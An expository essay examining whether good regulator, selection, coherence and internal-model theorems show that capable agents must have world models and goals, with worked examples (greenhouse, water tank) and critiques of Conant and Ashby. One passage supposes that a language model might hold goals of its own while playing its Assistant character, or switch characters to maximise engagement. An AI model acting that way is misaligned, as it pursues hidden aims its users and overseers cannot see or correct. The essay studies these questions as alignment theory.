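# Do good regulator and selection theorems show that capable agents have world models and goals?

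## The inference from good performance to models and goals

Good regulator theorems and selection theorems are mathematical results about what a system must be like if it performs well. A regulator is a system that acts on another system to keep some outcome steady or within a desired range. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Related results in control theory, economics and machine learning start from other assumptions. Some concern models of the environment, while others, the coherence theorems, concern goals. The coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility, the average of some numerical score over the possible outcomes.

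Several writers on AI risk join conclusions of this sort into a longer argument:

1. Selection produces systems that perform well. Selection is any process that keeps some systems and discards others by performance, such as training, evolution or market competition.
2. A system that performs well must have a world model, that is, information from which one can predict the effects of actions on the environment.
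3. A system that performs well and has a world model must also have goals.
4. Goals make a capable system dangerous, because it will pursue them with whatever ability it has, whether or not people share them.

If all four steps held, people could predict something about the inside of AI systems that nobody has yet built or inspected. They would need to know only that the systems had come through a demanding selection process, not their architecture or training data.

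The inference is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning in every step. In the first step, "perform well" means scoring well on whatever the selection process measured, but in a theorem it means doing well on the theorem's own set of tasks, which may be much larger. The meanings of "model" and "goal" change even more easily.

### A thermostat and a navigator

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns a heater on when the room falls below 19 °C and off when it rises above 21 °C. The thermostat is a regulator, and this switching rule is its policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

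Another example is a navigator, the imaginary robot vacuum cleaner in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). The robot sees a living room through a camera. Its neural network computes the robot's position on a simplified floor plan and uses that position to control the motors. Suppose the owner can also send the robot to a room by naming it. The robot then has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an input and chooses actions for that goal.

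Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. The world-model theorems of 2025 and 2026 express it as a fraction of the best achievable success probability. If the best possible controller would reach the kitchen on one battery charge in 90 of 100 attempts, and this robot does so in 81, its regret is (90 − 81)/90, or 0.1.

A world model for the robot would give the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of ending up in each next position $s'$ after each movement $a$ from each position $s$. The thermostat stores no such probabilities. Its designer knew that heaters warm rooms and chose a rule that relies on this, but the rule doesn't specify what happens after the heater comes on. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold.

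Suppose a manufacturer selects the robot's control program by writing a thousand candidates, running each in some test flats and shipping the best one. (Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, fits the definition of selection more loosely, because it changes a single network in small steps meant to improve its score and discards only that network's earlier settings.) If every test flat has the same layout and the kitchen is always the destination, a program that replays a fixed list of turns can score best. If the layout and destination change from run to run, the list is useless, and a program that still does well must be getting information about the layout from somewhere.

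The step from good performance to a world model rests on an intuition that needs proof. Engineers have long been able to build optimal controllers around a model of the environment, which shows that a model is one way to succeed, but not that it is the only way. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from this distinction and presents theorems meant to show that low average regret over a range of tasks requires a world model.

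### Three claims in the word "model"

In the weakest sense of the word, a system is a model of its environment if its actions correlate with the environment. A thermostat is a model in this sense, because someone who sees only whether the heater is running can make a fair guess at the temperature. Conant and Ashby use the word in nearly this sense, and a system can satisfy their definition without storing anything about how the environment works.

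A stronger claim is that someone can recover information about the environment from the system. One way is to question its behaviour: send the robot from every spot to every other spot, write down its first move each time, and redraw the floor plan from the answers. Another is to look inside. Li and colleagues give an exact version of this for neural networks. Split the network's computation into two stages, so that $f_1$ turns the input into internal activations $Z$ and $f_2$ turns $Z$ into the output. Let $\alpha$ be the process by which the world produces the input (the camera, in the robot's case), and let $\varphi$ be a function that reduces the world to a simplified description, such as a position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model, in their sense, if there is a simple function $g$ with

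$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every state $w$ of the world. "Simple" often means linear, and $\varphi$ has to be simple too. Without those restrictions the definition is empty, since one could pick any $g$ at all and call whatever came out a model.

Finding information about the world in a network's activations can be misleading, because the information may have been in the input from the start. Floris Takens proved that for many systems that evolve in $n$ dimensions, $2n+1$ successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct the full state. If a network receives such readings and a researcher then finds the full state in its activations, the network may not have done any sophisticated processing. So Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only when no comparably simple function could have extracted it directly from the input.

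The strongest claim is that the system stores a prediction and uses it. A network may not use all the information that can be recovered from it. For example, half of its activations may encode a perfect map while its output depends only on the other half. To rule this out, a researcher has to intervene on the network. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones, so the output did depend on it. But this neuron represents only how things are. A world model in the full sense must also represent the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues deliberately leave for later work.

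Even if a theorem proves that information can be recovered from every good performer, a good performer could still be a table of stored predictions, which limits what the theorems can establish. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Yet anyone with the table could work out from it how each move changes the board.

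### Two senses of goal-directedness

A system is behaviourally goal-directed if supposing that it pursues a goal predicts its actions well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a formal definition of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that we can predict what the system does by assuming that the decision optimises that function. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese, and a mouse that always takes the single best turn scores highest.

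The definition doesn't depend on what is inside the mouse, so it can be applied to any system, but behaviour tends to fit many goals at once. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same turns. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion seems too strong to cover every possible measure, but it is hard to dispute as a warning against inferring one particular goal from a limited set of observations.

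A system is structurally goal-directed if it contains a represented goal that its own processing uses to choose actions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is the way goals combine with new knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for this by changing the outcome of an animal's learned behaviour. For example, they might teach a rat to run to water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat, after only a little training, stops running to the old spot, that is evidence of a goal representation. If it carries on, the running looks like habit.

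A thermostat stores its dial setting and compares it with the thermometer to choose an action, so on a literal reading it has a represented goal. But it fails Abel and Ho's standard because it cannot combine the setting with the information that someone has replaced the heater. A flight simulator predicts what every movement of the stick will do to the aircraft but pursues no goal. A system can therefore have either a goal or a world model without the other, so any argument that a capable system has both must infer the goals from something other than the model.

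The two senses are hard to tell apart in a real system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes, shown to it as text, towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The moves alone do not show whether the model had acquired a small second goal or was merely distracted. Success or failure at a task does not settle whether a system has the goal either, because it may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it, or have other goals and go along with the task for as long as that serves them.

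The researchers then trained probes, small decoders that read a network's activations, and recovered a coarse map with rough positions for the model and the goal square. The model's moves broadly agreed with the map. Decoding shows that the information is recoverable, but showing that the model uses it to choose its moves would require altering the map and seeing the moves change.

The danger in the fourth step depends mostly on the structural sense. According to *Behavior versus structure*, a page of research notes on the problem, agent-like structure carries over to new inputs, while agent-like behaviour need not. Structure would add nothing to the safety case if people could observe a system's behaviour on every possible input, but they can't, and they want to know what the system will do in situations that no test covered.

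### Wentworth's selection theorems programme

*Selection Theorems* (2021), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, proposes a systematic search for results that would answer such questions. Wentworth borrows the term "type signature" from programming, where it describes the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. An agent's type signature describes its representation (the data structure that represents the agent, and its high-level parts), its interfaces (what passes between the parts, and between them and the environment), and its embedding (how this abstract description relates to the physical or computational system that implements it).

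Wentworth uses "selection theorem" for a result about which type signatures selection will favour in some broad class of environments. Such a theorem need not mention selection, and it may settle only one part of the signature. Ideally, a collection of these theorems would establish whether selected agents have world models, what the variables in those models correspond to in the world, what kind of thing the agents' goals are about, and whether the agents search for good actions inside the model or by trial and error in the world. One candidate signature, due to Scott Garrabrant, is $(A \to B) \to A$, where $A$ is the set of actions, $B$ is the set of outcomes, and $A \to B$ is a model of which outcome follows from which action. An agent of this type takes such a model as input and returns an action. A vacuum cleaner that uses its floor plan to choose actions has this form, but a thermostat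 does not, because it goes straight from a temperature reading to an action.

The coherence theorems give a partial answer. The representation is a utility function and a probability distribution. The interfaces are bets, because both functions take bet outcomes as inputs and the agent outputs a choice among bets. The embedding is only behavioural equivalence, so an agent counts if it chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, however it arrives at the choice.

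A coherence theorem typically shows that a strategy without the right signature is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does better. A prediction about real systems takes one more step, which Wentworth spells out in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021). Selection will remove the dominated strategy only if the better one is available and the selection process can find it.

The Kelly criterion, from the theory of betting, is a result directly about selection. Suppose bettors repeatedly stake money at even odds on a coin that favours them 60% of the time. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest expected wealth, but only $0.6^{10}$ of the people who do this, about 0.6%, have any money left after ten tosses. Staking 20% of one's money each time maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and in the long run that bettor's money grows by about 2% per toss, faster than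 under any other fixed fraction. Bettors who act as if they cared about the logarithm of wealth therefore end up with most of the money, and this result doesn't depend on assuming that they ought to care about it.

Replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah under the 2021 post, Wentworth wrote that the current coherence theorems "have major problems in their implicit assumptions", and that these problems are the main reason the theorems fail for real-world agents, especially humans. The theorems tend to assume a money-like resource and an agent without internal state. Economists know that a financial market need not behave like a single maximiser of expected utility, even though markets are the standard example of a system that no other strategy dominates. Markets have internal state on which nobody can bet. Once the theory allows for this, it describes a committee of maximisers with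 different utility functions, though Wentworth notes that the version with probabilities is only a conjecture. Wentworth also reminded Shah that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from reward, often have internal state too.

Most existing theorems also describe optimal systems, which selection rarely produces. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth expects the key results to concern optima that are broad and robust, meaning that small changes to the system or to the environment, respectively, reduce performance only slightly. Evolution and gradient descent have trouble finding a design when all similar designs perform badly.

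The same post repeats an informal argument for why robustness should favour agents. A choice fixed during training has to work in every environment the system will meet, while a choice made when the system is running can use what it observes there. The more the best choice varies with the environment, the more there is to gain from having the system do its own searching. This is the closest the programme comes to linking selection to goals, and Wentworth says the argument still needs to be properly formalised. A couple of years later Thomas Kwa, another LessWrong user, commented under the original post that little research on selection theorems had followed. More has followed since, including Nayebi's 2026 results, which are called selection theorems.

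### Whether "agent" is the right category

Wentworth's question presupposes that selection produces agents. The LessWrong user DragonGod doubted this in an otherwise enthusiastic review of Wentworth's post. Language models that have learned only to predict text are powerful products of optimisation, but they do not match the traditional picture of an agent. If the AI systems that end up mattering are mostly trained this way, theorems about agents may not apply to them. One can describe any physical system as an agent in an environment, but DragonGod observes that describing a calculator this way does not help anyone predict what it will do. DragonGod proposes theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces, including agents.

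A more recent form of the worry concerns where in a trained system the agent is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users interact with. They leave open how complete this account is and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals that show in its behaviour belong to the simulated character. At the other end, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, the network might acquire a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If it were trained to keep users engaged, it could switch until it found a character that held the user's attention. The whole system would then push towards engagement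 even though no character had that aim.

This objection weakens the inference from performance to goals more than the inference to a world model. A good predictor of text needs information about the world whether or not it is an agent. But a theorem that concludes "the system acts as if it maximised a utility function" applies to whatever made the choices in its premises. If a character simulated by the network made those choices, they may not reveal much about what the network would do while simulating a different character. The strength of the objection probably depends on how the network was trained. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random settings have reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning without any human games, so whatever is trying to win in those networks is not a character learned from human text.

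## The good regulator theorem of 1970

The claim that good control requires a model usually traces back to a short proof in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). By then engineers were already building models of air traffic and of the flow of money between banks, but they regarded model-making as optional. Conant and Ashby tried to prove that it was necessary. If they were right, the designer of an airport traffic controller could start with a model without worrying that the work might be wasted, and brain scientists would know in advance that a brain has to model its environment.

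### Setup and statement

The theorem involves three variables. $S$ is the state of the system under regulation, which Conant and Ashby call the reguland. $R$ is what the regulator does, and $Z$ is the outcome. A fixed rule $\psi$ gives the outcome for each combination of $R$ and $S$, so $Z = \psi(R, S)$. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. The bird and the gun make up $S$, the events in the hunter's brain make up $R$, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. The states occur with fixed probabilities $p(S)$. The theorem characterizes the regulator only by $p(R \mid S)$, the probability that it takes each action in each state.

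Conant and Ashby first define a good regulator as most people would, as one that keeps the outcome inside a set $G$ of good outcomes. They then mention two other criteria, a small average deviation on some numerical scale and a small entropy, and they adopt the entropy criterion for the proof. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same, 1 bit if two outcomes each occur half the time, and about 0.47 bits if they split 90/10. An optimal regulator, in the theorem's sense, makes the entropy $H(Z)$ as small as possible. This measure has the advantage of working for outcomes that people can sort into kinds but cannot put on a numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

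The theorem is that "the simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" produces events that are "related to the events S by a mapping" $h: S \to R$. A mapping assigns exactly one action to each state, so the simplest regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy never randomise. Conant and Ashby take this to mean that the regulator is a model of the system, because $h$ translates the system's states into the regulator's actions.

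### The proof

The main step in the proof is a lemma. According to the lemma, if an optimal regulator sometimes takes action $r_1$ in state $s_j$ and sometimes takes $r_2$, both actions must lead to the same outcome in that state.

To see why, suppose they lead to different outcomes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that $z_1$ is at least as likely overall as $z_2$. The regulator could take $r_1$ slightly more often in $s_j$ and $r_2$ slightly less often. This moves a small amount of probability $\Delta$ from $z_2$ to $z_1$, and as it does so the entropy changes at the rate

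$$\frac{dH}{d\Delta} = \log_2 \frac{p(z_2) - \Delta}{p(z_1) + \Delta}$$

The fraction is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. But by assumption the regulator already achieved the lowest possible entropy, so the two actions cannot have led to different outcomes.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby remove this randomness by giving one of the tied actions in each state probability 1. This leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator a mapping from states to actions. They end the proof by calling this the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense".

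### A worked example

Suppose a grower has to get a fresh tray of seedlings through each day, and days are equally likely to be cold ($s_1$) or hot ($s_2$). The grower can run an electric heater ($r_1$), a fan ($r_2$) or a gas heater ($r_3$). The seedlings either live ($a$) or die ($b$):

| | Electric heater, $r_1$ | Fan, $r_2$ | Gas heater, $r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day, $s_1$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
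| Hot day, $s_2$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ |

A grower who ignores the weather and tosses a coin each morning to choose between the heater and the fan loses half the trays, so the entropy is 1 bit. The lemma implies that this grower can do better, because the heater and the fan lead to different outcomes on the same kind of day. If the grower always runs the heater on cold days but keeps tossing the coin on hot ones, 75% of the trays live and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits. If the grower always runs the fan on hot days as well, every tray lives and the entropy is 0. This policy is a mapping from states to actions, as the theorem requires.

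Other policies also reach 0 bits. The grower could toss a coin to choose between the two heaters on cold days and run the fan on hot days. Every tray still lives, but the action is no longer a function of the weather. The grower could also run the fan on cold days and a heater on hot days. Every tray would die, but this policy is also optimal by the entropy criterion.

Conant and Ashby set this last possibility aside by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, which is false here. They say that dropping the assumption would only complicate the proof, which seems right because the lemma compares each regulator only with a slightly altered version of itself. The theorem then applies equally to the grower who saves every tray and the one who kills every tray.

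If the grower also has an insulated cover ($r_4$) that keeps the seedlings alive in either kind of weather, using it every day is optimal. This policy is also a mapping from states to actions, because it sends both states to $r_4$. So a grower who never looks at the weather is still a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition.

### Where the proof falls short of the title

The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper for a 2016 blog post but got stuck, because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly. He offered a guess at the core of the theorem instead. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper.

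One problem is the word "every" in the title, since the grower who tosses a coin between two heaters is a perfectly good regulator but not a model. Conant and Ashby admit this in their comments on the theorem, where they call the optimal regulators that are not models "all unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that even in its own terms the 1970 paper doesn't quite show what its title claims, and they credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this. "Complex" may also be the wrong word, since Thobani (2024) points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a noise-free regulator might take more work to design than a noisy one.

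This is probably the mildest of the theorem's defects, since anyone can turn the coin-tossing grower into a model without making it perform worse. It still matters for arguments about selection, because a process that scores only outcomes gives both growers the same score and so doesn't favour the simpler one.

#### Seeing the state directly

Wentworth also noticed that Conant and Ashby describe one problem and solve another. In their main diagram, a disturbance affects both the system and the regulator, so the regulator has to respond to the disturbance without seeing the system's state. In the proof, however, they choose $p(R \mid S)$ freely, which is possible only if the regulator has perfect information about $S$.

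The lemma's conclusion fails in the greenhouse example if the insulated cover is removed and the grower relies on a forecast that is wrong one day in ten, whether the day is cold or hot. The best available policy is to believe the forecast, which saves 90% of the trays and leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. On cold days this grower runs the heater nine times in ten and the fan the rest of the time, and those actions have different outcomes. The lemma rules this out for an optimal regulator. Its proof changes what the regulator does on cold days alone, which this grower can't do because the grower can't always tell cold days from hot ones.

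Wentworth shows that the argument does go through if the regulator's input always contains enough information to work out $S$ exactly. The regulator's action must then be a function of $S$ even though it never sees $S$ itself. This is a more interesting result, and Wentworth thinks it is what Conant and Ashby intended. But it establishes only that the regulator behaves like one that first works out the state and then acts on it. A regulator could get the same behaviour from a direct rule linking inputs to actions. (Wentworth goes on to prove a different theorem, in which limited memory does force a regulator to keep a model.)

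A model is most useful when the regulator has to infer the state from indirect evidence. The 1970 proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the regulator can see $S$.

It is also doubtful whether the theorem covers ordinary feedback control. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from regulators that respond to an error after it has appeared. A cow has both kinds. Its brain increases heat production if its blood cools, but normally its skin detects cold air first and its body reacts before the blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. They concentrate on the other kind but maintain that the theorem applies to both.

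In the comments on the LessWrong post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome $Z$, rather than $S$. Its actions then change that temperature, so cause and effect run in a loop that the theorem's diagram does not contain. Others replied that one can unroll the loop into a series of short time steps, with each reading feeding into the next action. Kennaway did not accept this, and pointed out that precise temperature controllers work with only a single sensor and a few well-tuned parameters.

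The unrolling seems mathematically valid, but it does not give a thermostat the perfect information that the proof needs. The thermostat's latest reading can count as part of the state at the next step, but so must any draught that arrives during that step, and the thermostat cannot detect the draught in advance.

#### Low entropy and good outcomes

Conant and Ashby's criterion counts the grower who kills every tray as a good regulator, which seems awkward, but they were open about choosing it. They listed the alternatives and stated that by "successful regulation" they would mean minimal $H(Z)$. Wentworth considers the criterion a choice, not one of the theorem's problems.

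Thobani reports a further defence suggested by a reviewer: Conant and Ashby may have thought that the hard part of regulation is confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that the choice of range is a matter of preference. This defence works well for the greenhouse as described so far. The grower who kills every tray has to track the weather as closely as the one who saves every tray, and would only need to swap the devices to save them all.

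The defence is weaker when a bad outcome is easier to guarantee than a good one. A grower who never waters the seedlings also achieves 0 bits of entropy, and needs no knowledge to do so. In such an environment, the theorem's "optimal" regulator may be one that any sensible selection process would reject.

A grower who wants low entropy has to consider hot days when deciding what to do on cold days, because saving the trays on cold days lowers the entropy only if the trays on hot days tend to live too. A grower who wants live seedlings can decide what to do on each kind of day separately. Wentworth therefore treats minimising entropy as a different kind of problem from maximising expected utility, and was unsure whether a version of the theorem for regulators with imperfect information, which he proved for expected utility, would also hold for entropy.

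#### What counts as a model

The theorem's most serious defect is its definition of a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise the theorem as showing that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy. They object that this policy could take the same action in every state, and they do not regard it as meaningful evidence that the agent has a model.

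Thobani illustrates the point with golf. Let $S$ be the location of the hole and $R$ the angle of the putter, and suppose the ground slopes so that the ball goes in whatever the angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model where the hole is in any interesting sense. Wentworth gives an example at the other extreme, where a regulator that just copies the state it is shown also counts as a model, however complicated the system is.

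In the abstract, Conant and Ashby make the stronger claim that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism normally pairs things one to one, so that nothing is lost, whereas $h$ can send any number of states to the same action. They were aware of the difficulty. After discussing possible models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, they conclude that there are as many definitions of isomorphism as of model. They also remark that one could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They believed that their own definition picked out a case worth stating, but the example of the insulated cover suggests that it is too loose for the use they made of it.

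Sometimes the regulator's actions carry information about the state. With only the two heaters and the fan, each device leads to a different outcome on cold days than on hot days, so the grower must use different devices on cold and hot days to keep the outcome constant. A neighbour who sees which device is running can then tell whether the day is cold or hot. With the cover, the neighbour cannot tell. So even in the weak sense that its actions correlate with its environment, a good regulator is a model only for some $\psi$, and the theorem does not restrict $\psi$ to those cases.

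Even a regulator whose actions reveal the state need not have a world model. Suppose the fan also keeps seedlings alive on cold days. Running the heater on cold days and the fan on hot days would still be optimal. The neighbour could watch this policy forever without finding out what the fan does on a cold day.

### From the theorem to the brain

In the abstract, Conant and Ashby draw the corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. They conclude the paper by saying that whether the brain does this is no longer in question, because "it must". They also write that a model must have been built even if nobody set out to build one and it simply developed as the regulator improved.

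The proof doesn't support any of this. It doesn't include learning or memory, and it describes the regulator only by how often it takes each action in each state. Applied to a brain, it shows that if the brain saw the state of its environment perfectly, minimised the entropy of some outcome and used no needless randomness, its responses would be a function of that state, which could also be true of a set of fixed reflexes.

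Later authors have mostly cited the corollary, and Thobani gives several examples from cognitive science. In 2013, Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada cited the theorem as proof that the brain must build and use a model of its physical and social environment. By a model they meant something that lets a person form expectations and simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function from states to actions. In 2021, Piantadosi cited the theorem as showing that a good controller must contain a model whose dynamics mirror those of the system it controls. Thobani lists five other works in psychology and neuroscience that rely on the theorem or on related results. Virgo and colleagues see the theorem's influence in some work on the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems maintain themselves.

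The same habit appears in writing about AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the conclusion in Conant and Ashby's abstract that making a model is "thus necessary" and presents it as proved. *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, rejects an argument that uses the theorem to support machine consciousness, but "grants entirely" that regulation requires internal models. Its example is a thermostat, which doesn't fit the theorem's setup.

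Some recent papers are more careful. Li and colleagues call the spirit of the 1970 paper inspirational, but they do not find the theorem useful for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) acknowledges criticism of the theorem's loose definitions and its proof before offering a regulator theorem built on different foundations. A LessWrong curator who featured *A Straightforward Explanation* wondered how much other work cites the theorem because people believed the 1970 paper's title without checking whether the proof supports it. The citations don't show who read the proof, but several credit it with a conclusion it does not reach.

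Brains and capable AI systems may need models, but showing this would take a different argument. Some authors cite the theorem together with the internal model principle from control theory. Atkeson, in a 2020 paper of advice for students new to robot learning, cited both as showing that learning an optimal policy means learning a model. The internal model principle makes stronger assumptions and defines a model more strictly, so the objection from constant policies does not directly apply to it.

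## The internal model principle in control theory

The internal model principle is a family of results from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with designing regulators. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) gives the classic form. It covers linear systems, whose equations contain only sums and constant multiples of the variables, under disturbances that follow a fixed law, such as a constant push or a steady oscillation. If a controller brings the outcome exactly to its target in the long run, and still does so after small changes to the system's parameters, then it must use feedback from the outcome and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. This copy has to change over time as the disturbance does, whereas any function from states to actions counted as a model in the 1970 theorem.

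### A constant disturbance

Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which a water tank is too warm, and suppose it changes at the rate

$$x' = -x + u + d$$

The term $-x$ is the tank's natural drift back to the right temperature, $u$ is the controller's output, and $d = 2$ is a constant source of unwanted heat. Control theorists call the tank the plant. With no controller, $x$ settles at 2.

A simple controller responds in proportion to the error, with $u = -Kx$. Then $x$ settles at $2/(1+K)$, which is 0.2 for $K = 9$ and 0.02 for $K = 99$. No value of $K$ brings $x$ to 0, because the controller's output is zero when the error is zero, and then nothing opposes the heat.

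An integrator adds up the error over time, so that $u' = -x$. Its output keeps changing as long as there is an error, so the system can come to rest only at $x = 0$. It does come to rest there, because combining the two equations gives $x'' + x' + x = 0$, whose solutions oscillate and die out. At rest, $0 = u + 2$, so the controller's output is $-2$.

The controller's state now represents the disturbance. If $d$ rises to 3, the error returns and drives the output to $-3$. If a fault halves the effect of the controller's output on the tank, the output settles at $-4$ and the temperature is still right. A controller with its output fixed at $-2$ would fail in both cases. A constant disturbance obeys $d' = 0$ and an integrator with no error obeys $u' = 0$, and this shared law is the internal model.

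### A disturbance that oscillates

Now let $d = 2\sin t$. To hold $x$ at 0, the controller must produce $-2\sin t$ while the error is zero, but an integrator's output stays constant when the error is zero. The integrator above makes the swing in $x$ larger, between $-2$ and 2 instead of between about $-1.4$ and 1.4 without a controller.

A controller with two internal variables, $p$ and $q$, solves the problem:

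$$p' = q, \qquad q' = -p - x, \qquad u = q$$

When $x = 0$, these are the equations of a frictionless oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance. The error adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation until $q = -2\sin t$. The error is then zero, and the oscillation continues without it.

Purdue University's *The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a course handout, derives a formula that helps explain why the frequencies must match. If a feedback loop has to follow a signal $R$, the error is

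$$E = \frac{R}{1 + G_p G_c}$$

where $G_p$ and $G_c$ describe how strongly the plant and the controller amplify each frequency. The same denominator appears when the loop has to cancel a disturbance. If $G_p$ is finite, as it is for the tank, the error at a given frequency vanishes only if $G_c$ is infinite there. A frictionless oscillator has infinite amplification at its own frequency, which is resonance, and an integrator has it at frequency zero, which is a constant signal. An oscillator with the wrong frequency amplifies the disturbance only by a finite amount, so some error remains.

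These examples also show how little the internal model contains. The oscillator matches the disturbance's frequency, but nothing in the oscillator describes the tank. The same integrator works for every plant of the form $x' = -ax + bu + d$ with positive $a$ and $b$, so no one could work out $a$ and $b$ from its design. And the disturbance is by definition something the controller can't affect. So even where the principle applies perfectly, it doesn't show that the controller has a world model in the sense of information about the effects of its actions.

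The internal model principle also depends on regulation being perfect. The proportional controller with $K = 99$ removes 99% of the error without any copy of the disturbance. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, acknowledges that feedback alone can reduce the error, but only with high amplification. High amplification also magnifies sensor noise, but a selection process that tolerates small errors could well produce a controller that uses it.

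### Wonham's general version

The classical principle is a result about linear systems. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, no complete nonlinear version with equally strong guarantees is available without extra assumptions about the system's structure. Wonham's 2018 note takes a more abstract route and uses only sets and functions. An outside system generates the disturbances (or the signal to follow), and it, the plant and the controller all change deterministically from one step to the next. The theorem has four assumptions:

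- Internal stability means that, from any starting point, everything settles into a set of joint states with exactly one joint state for each state of the outside system. The outside state then determines the controller's state, so there is a function $f$ from outside states to controller states.
- Perfect regulation means that all of these joint states are on target.
- Error feedback means that, while the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The idea is that outside influences reach the controller only as errors, and on target there are none.
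- Detectability means that if two outside states differ, the sequences of controller states that accompany them will differ sooner or later.

Suppose $f$ sent two different outside states to the same controller state. Both situations are on target, so by error feedback the controller moves to the same next state in each. The same holds at every later step, so the two sequences of controller states are identical. Detectability rules this out, so $f$ must be one-to-one. Each step of the outside system then matches one step of the controller. For the integrator, $f(d) = -d$.

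Thobani points out that much of this is assumed from the start. Internal stability supplies the function $f$, and error feedback supplies the controller's independent dynamics. The theorem proves only that $f$ is one-to-one. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, a LessWrong post that explains the proof, asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. The author replied that this "sounds about right", and that the interesting claim is that working controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions.

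Wonham's partial answer is a second version of the theorem that derives error feedback instead of assuming it. This version requires regulation to stay perfect while the parameters of the outside system and the plant vary. They must vary enough that a given controller state can occur with every possible state of the outside system and the plant. If the controller must move to the same next state in all these cases, that next state cannot depend on anything outside the controller. This replaces a strong assumption about the controller with a strong one about the range of conditions it can handle.

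Detectability is easier to satisfy than it looks. If the controller never responds differently to two outside states, Wonham allows them to be merged into one. For the grower in the greenhouse example who uses the insulated cover every day, hot and cold days merge, and the grower becomes a perfect model of weather that has only one state. So the principle avoids the objection from constant policies, but only because it ignores differences between outside states that never affect the controller's behaviour.

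### Which controllers the assumptions leave out

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, rebuild the theorem one assumption at a time to see what each contributes. They consider the error feedback assumption quite strong and note that many control strategies violate it. For example, if there is noise and the target is a band instead of a point, the controller has to keep reacting while inside the band to stay there.

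They find it even harder to justify the assumption that the outside state determines the state of everything else. The thermostat that switches at 19 °C and 21 °C violates both assumptions. Its next state depends on the room's temperature even when the room is within the band. If the outside temperature stays at 5 °C, the room still warms and cools in cycles, so a single outside state occurs with many joint states. The principle therefore doesn't apply to this thermostat.

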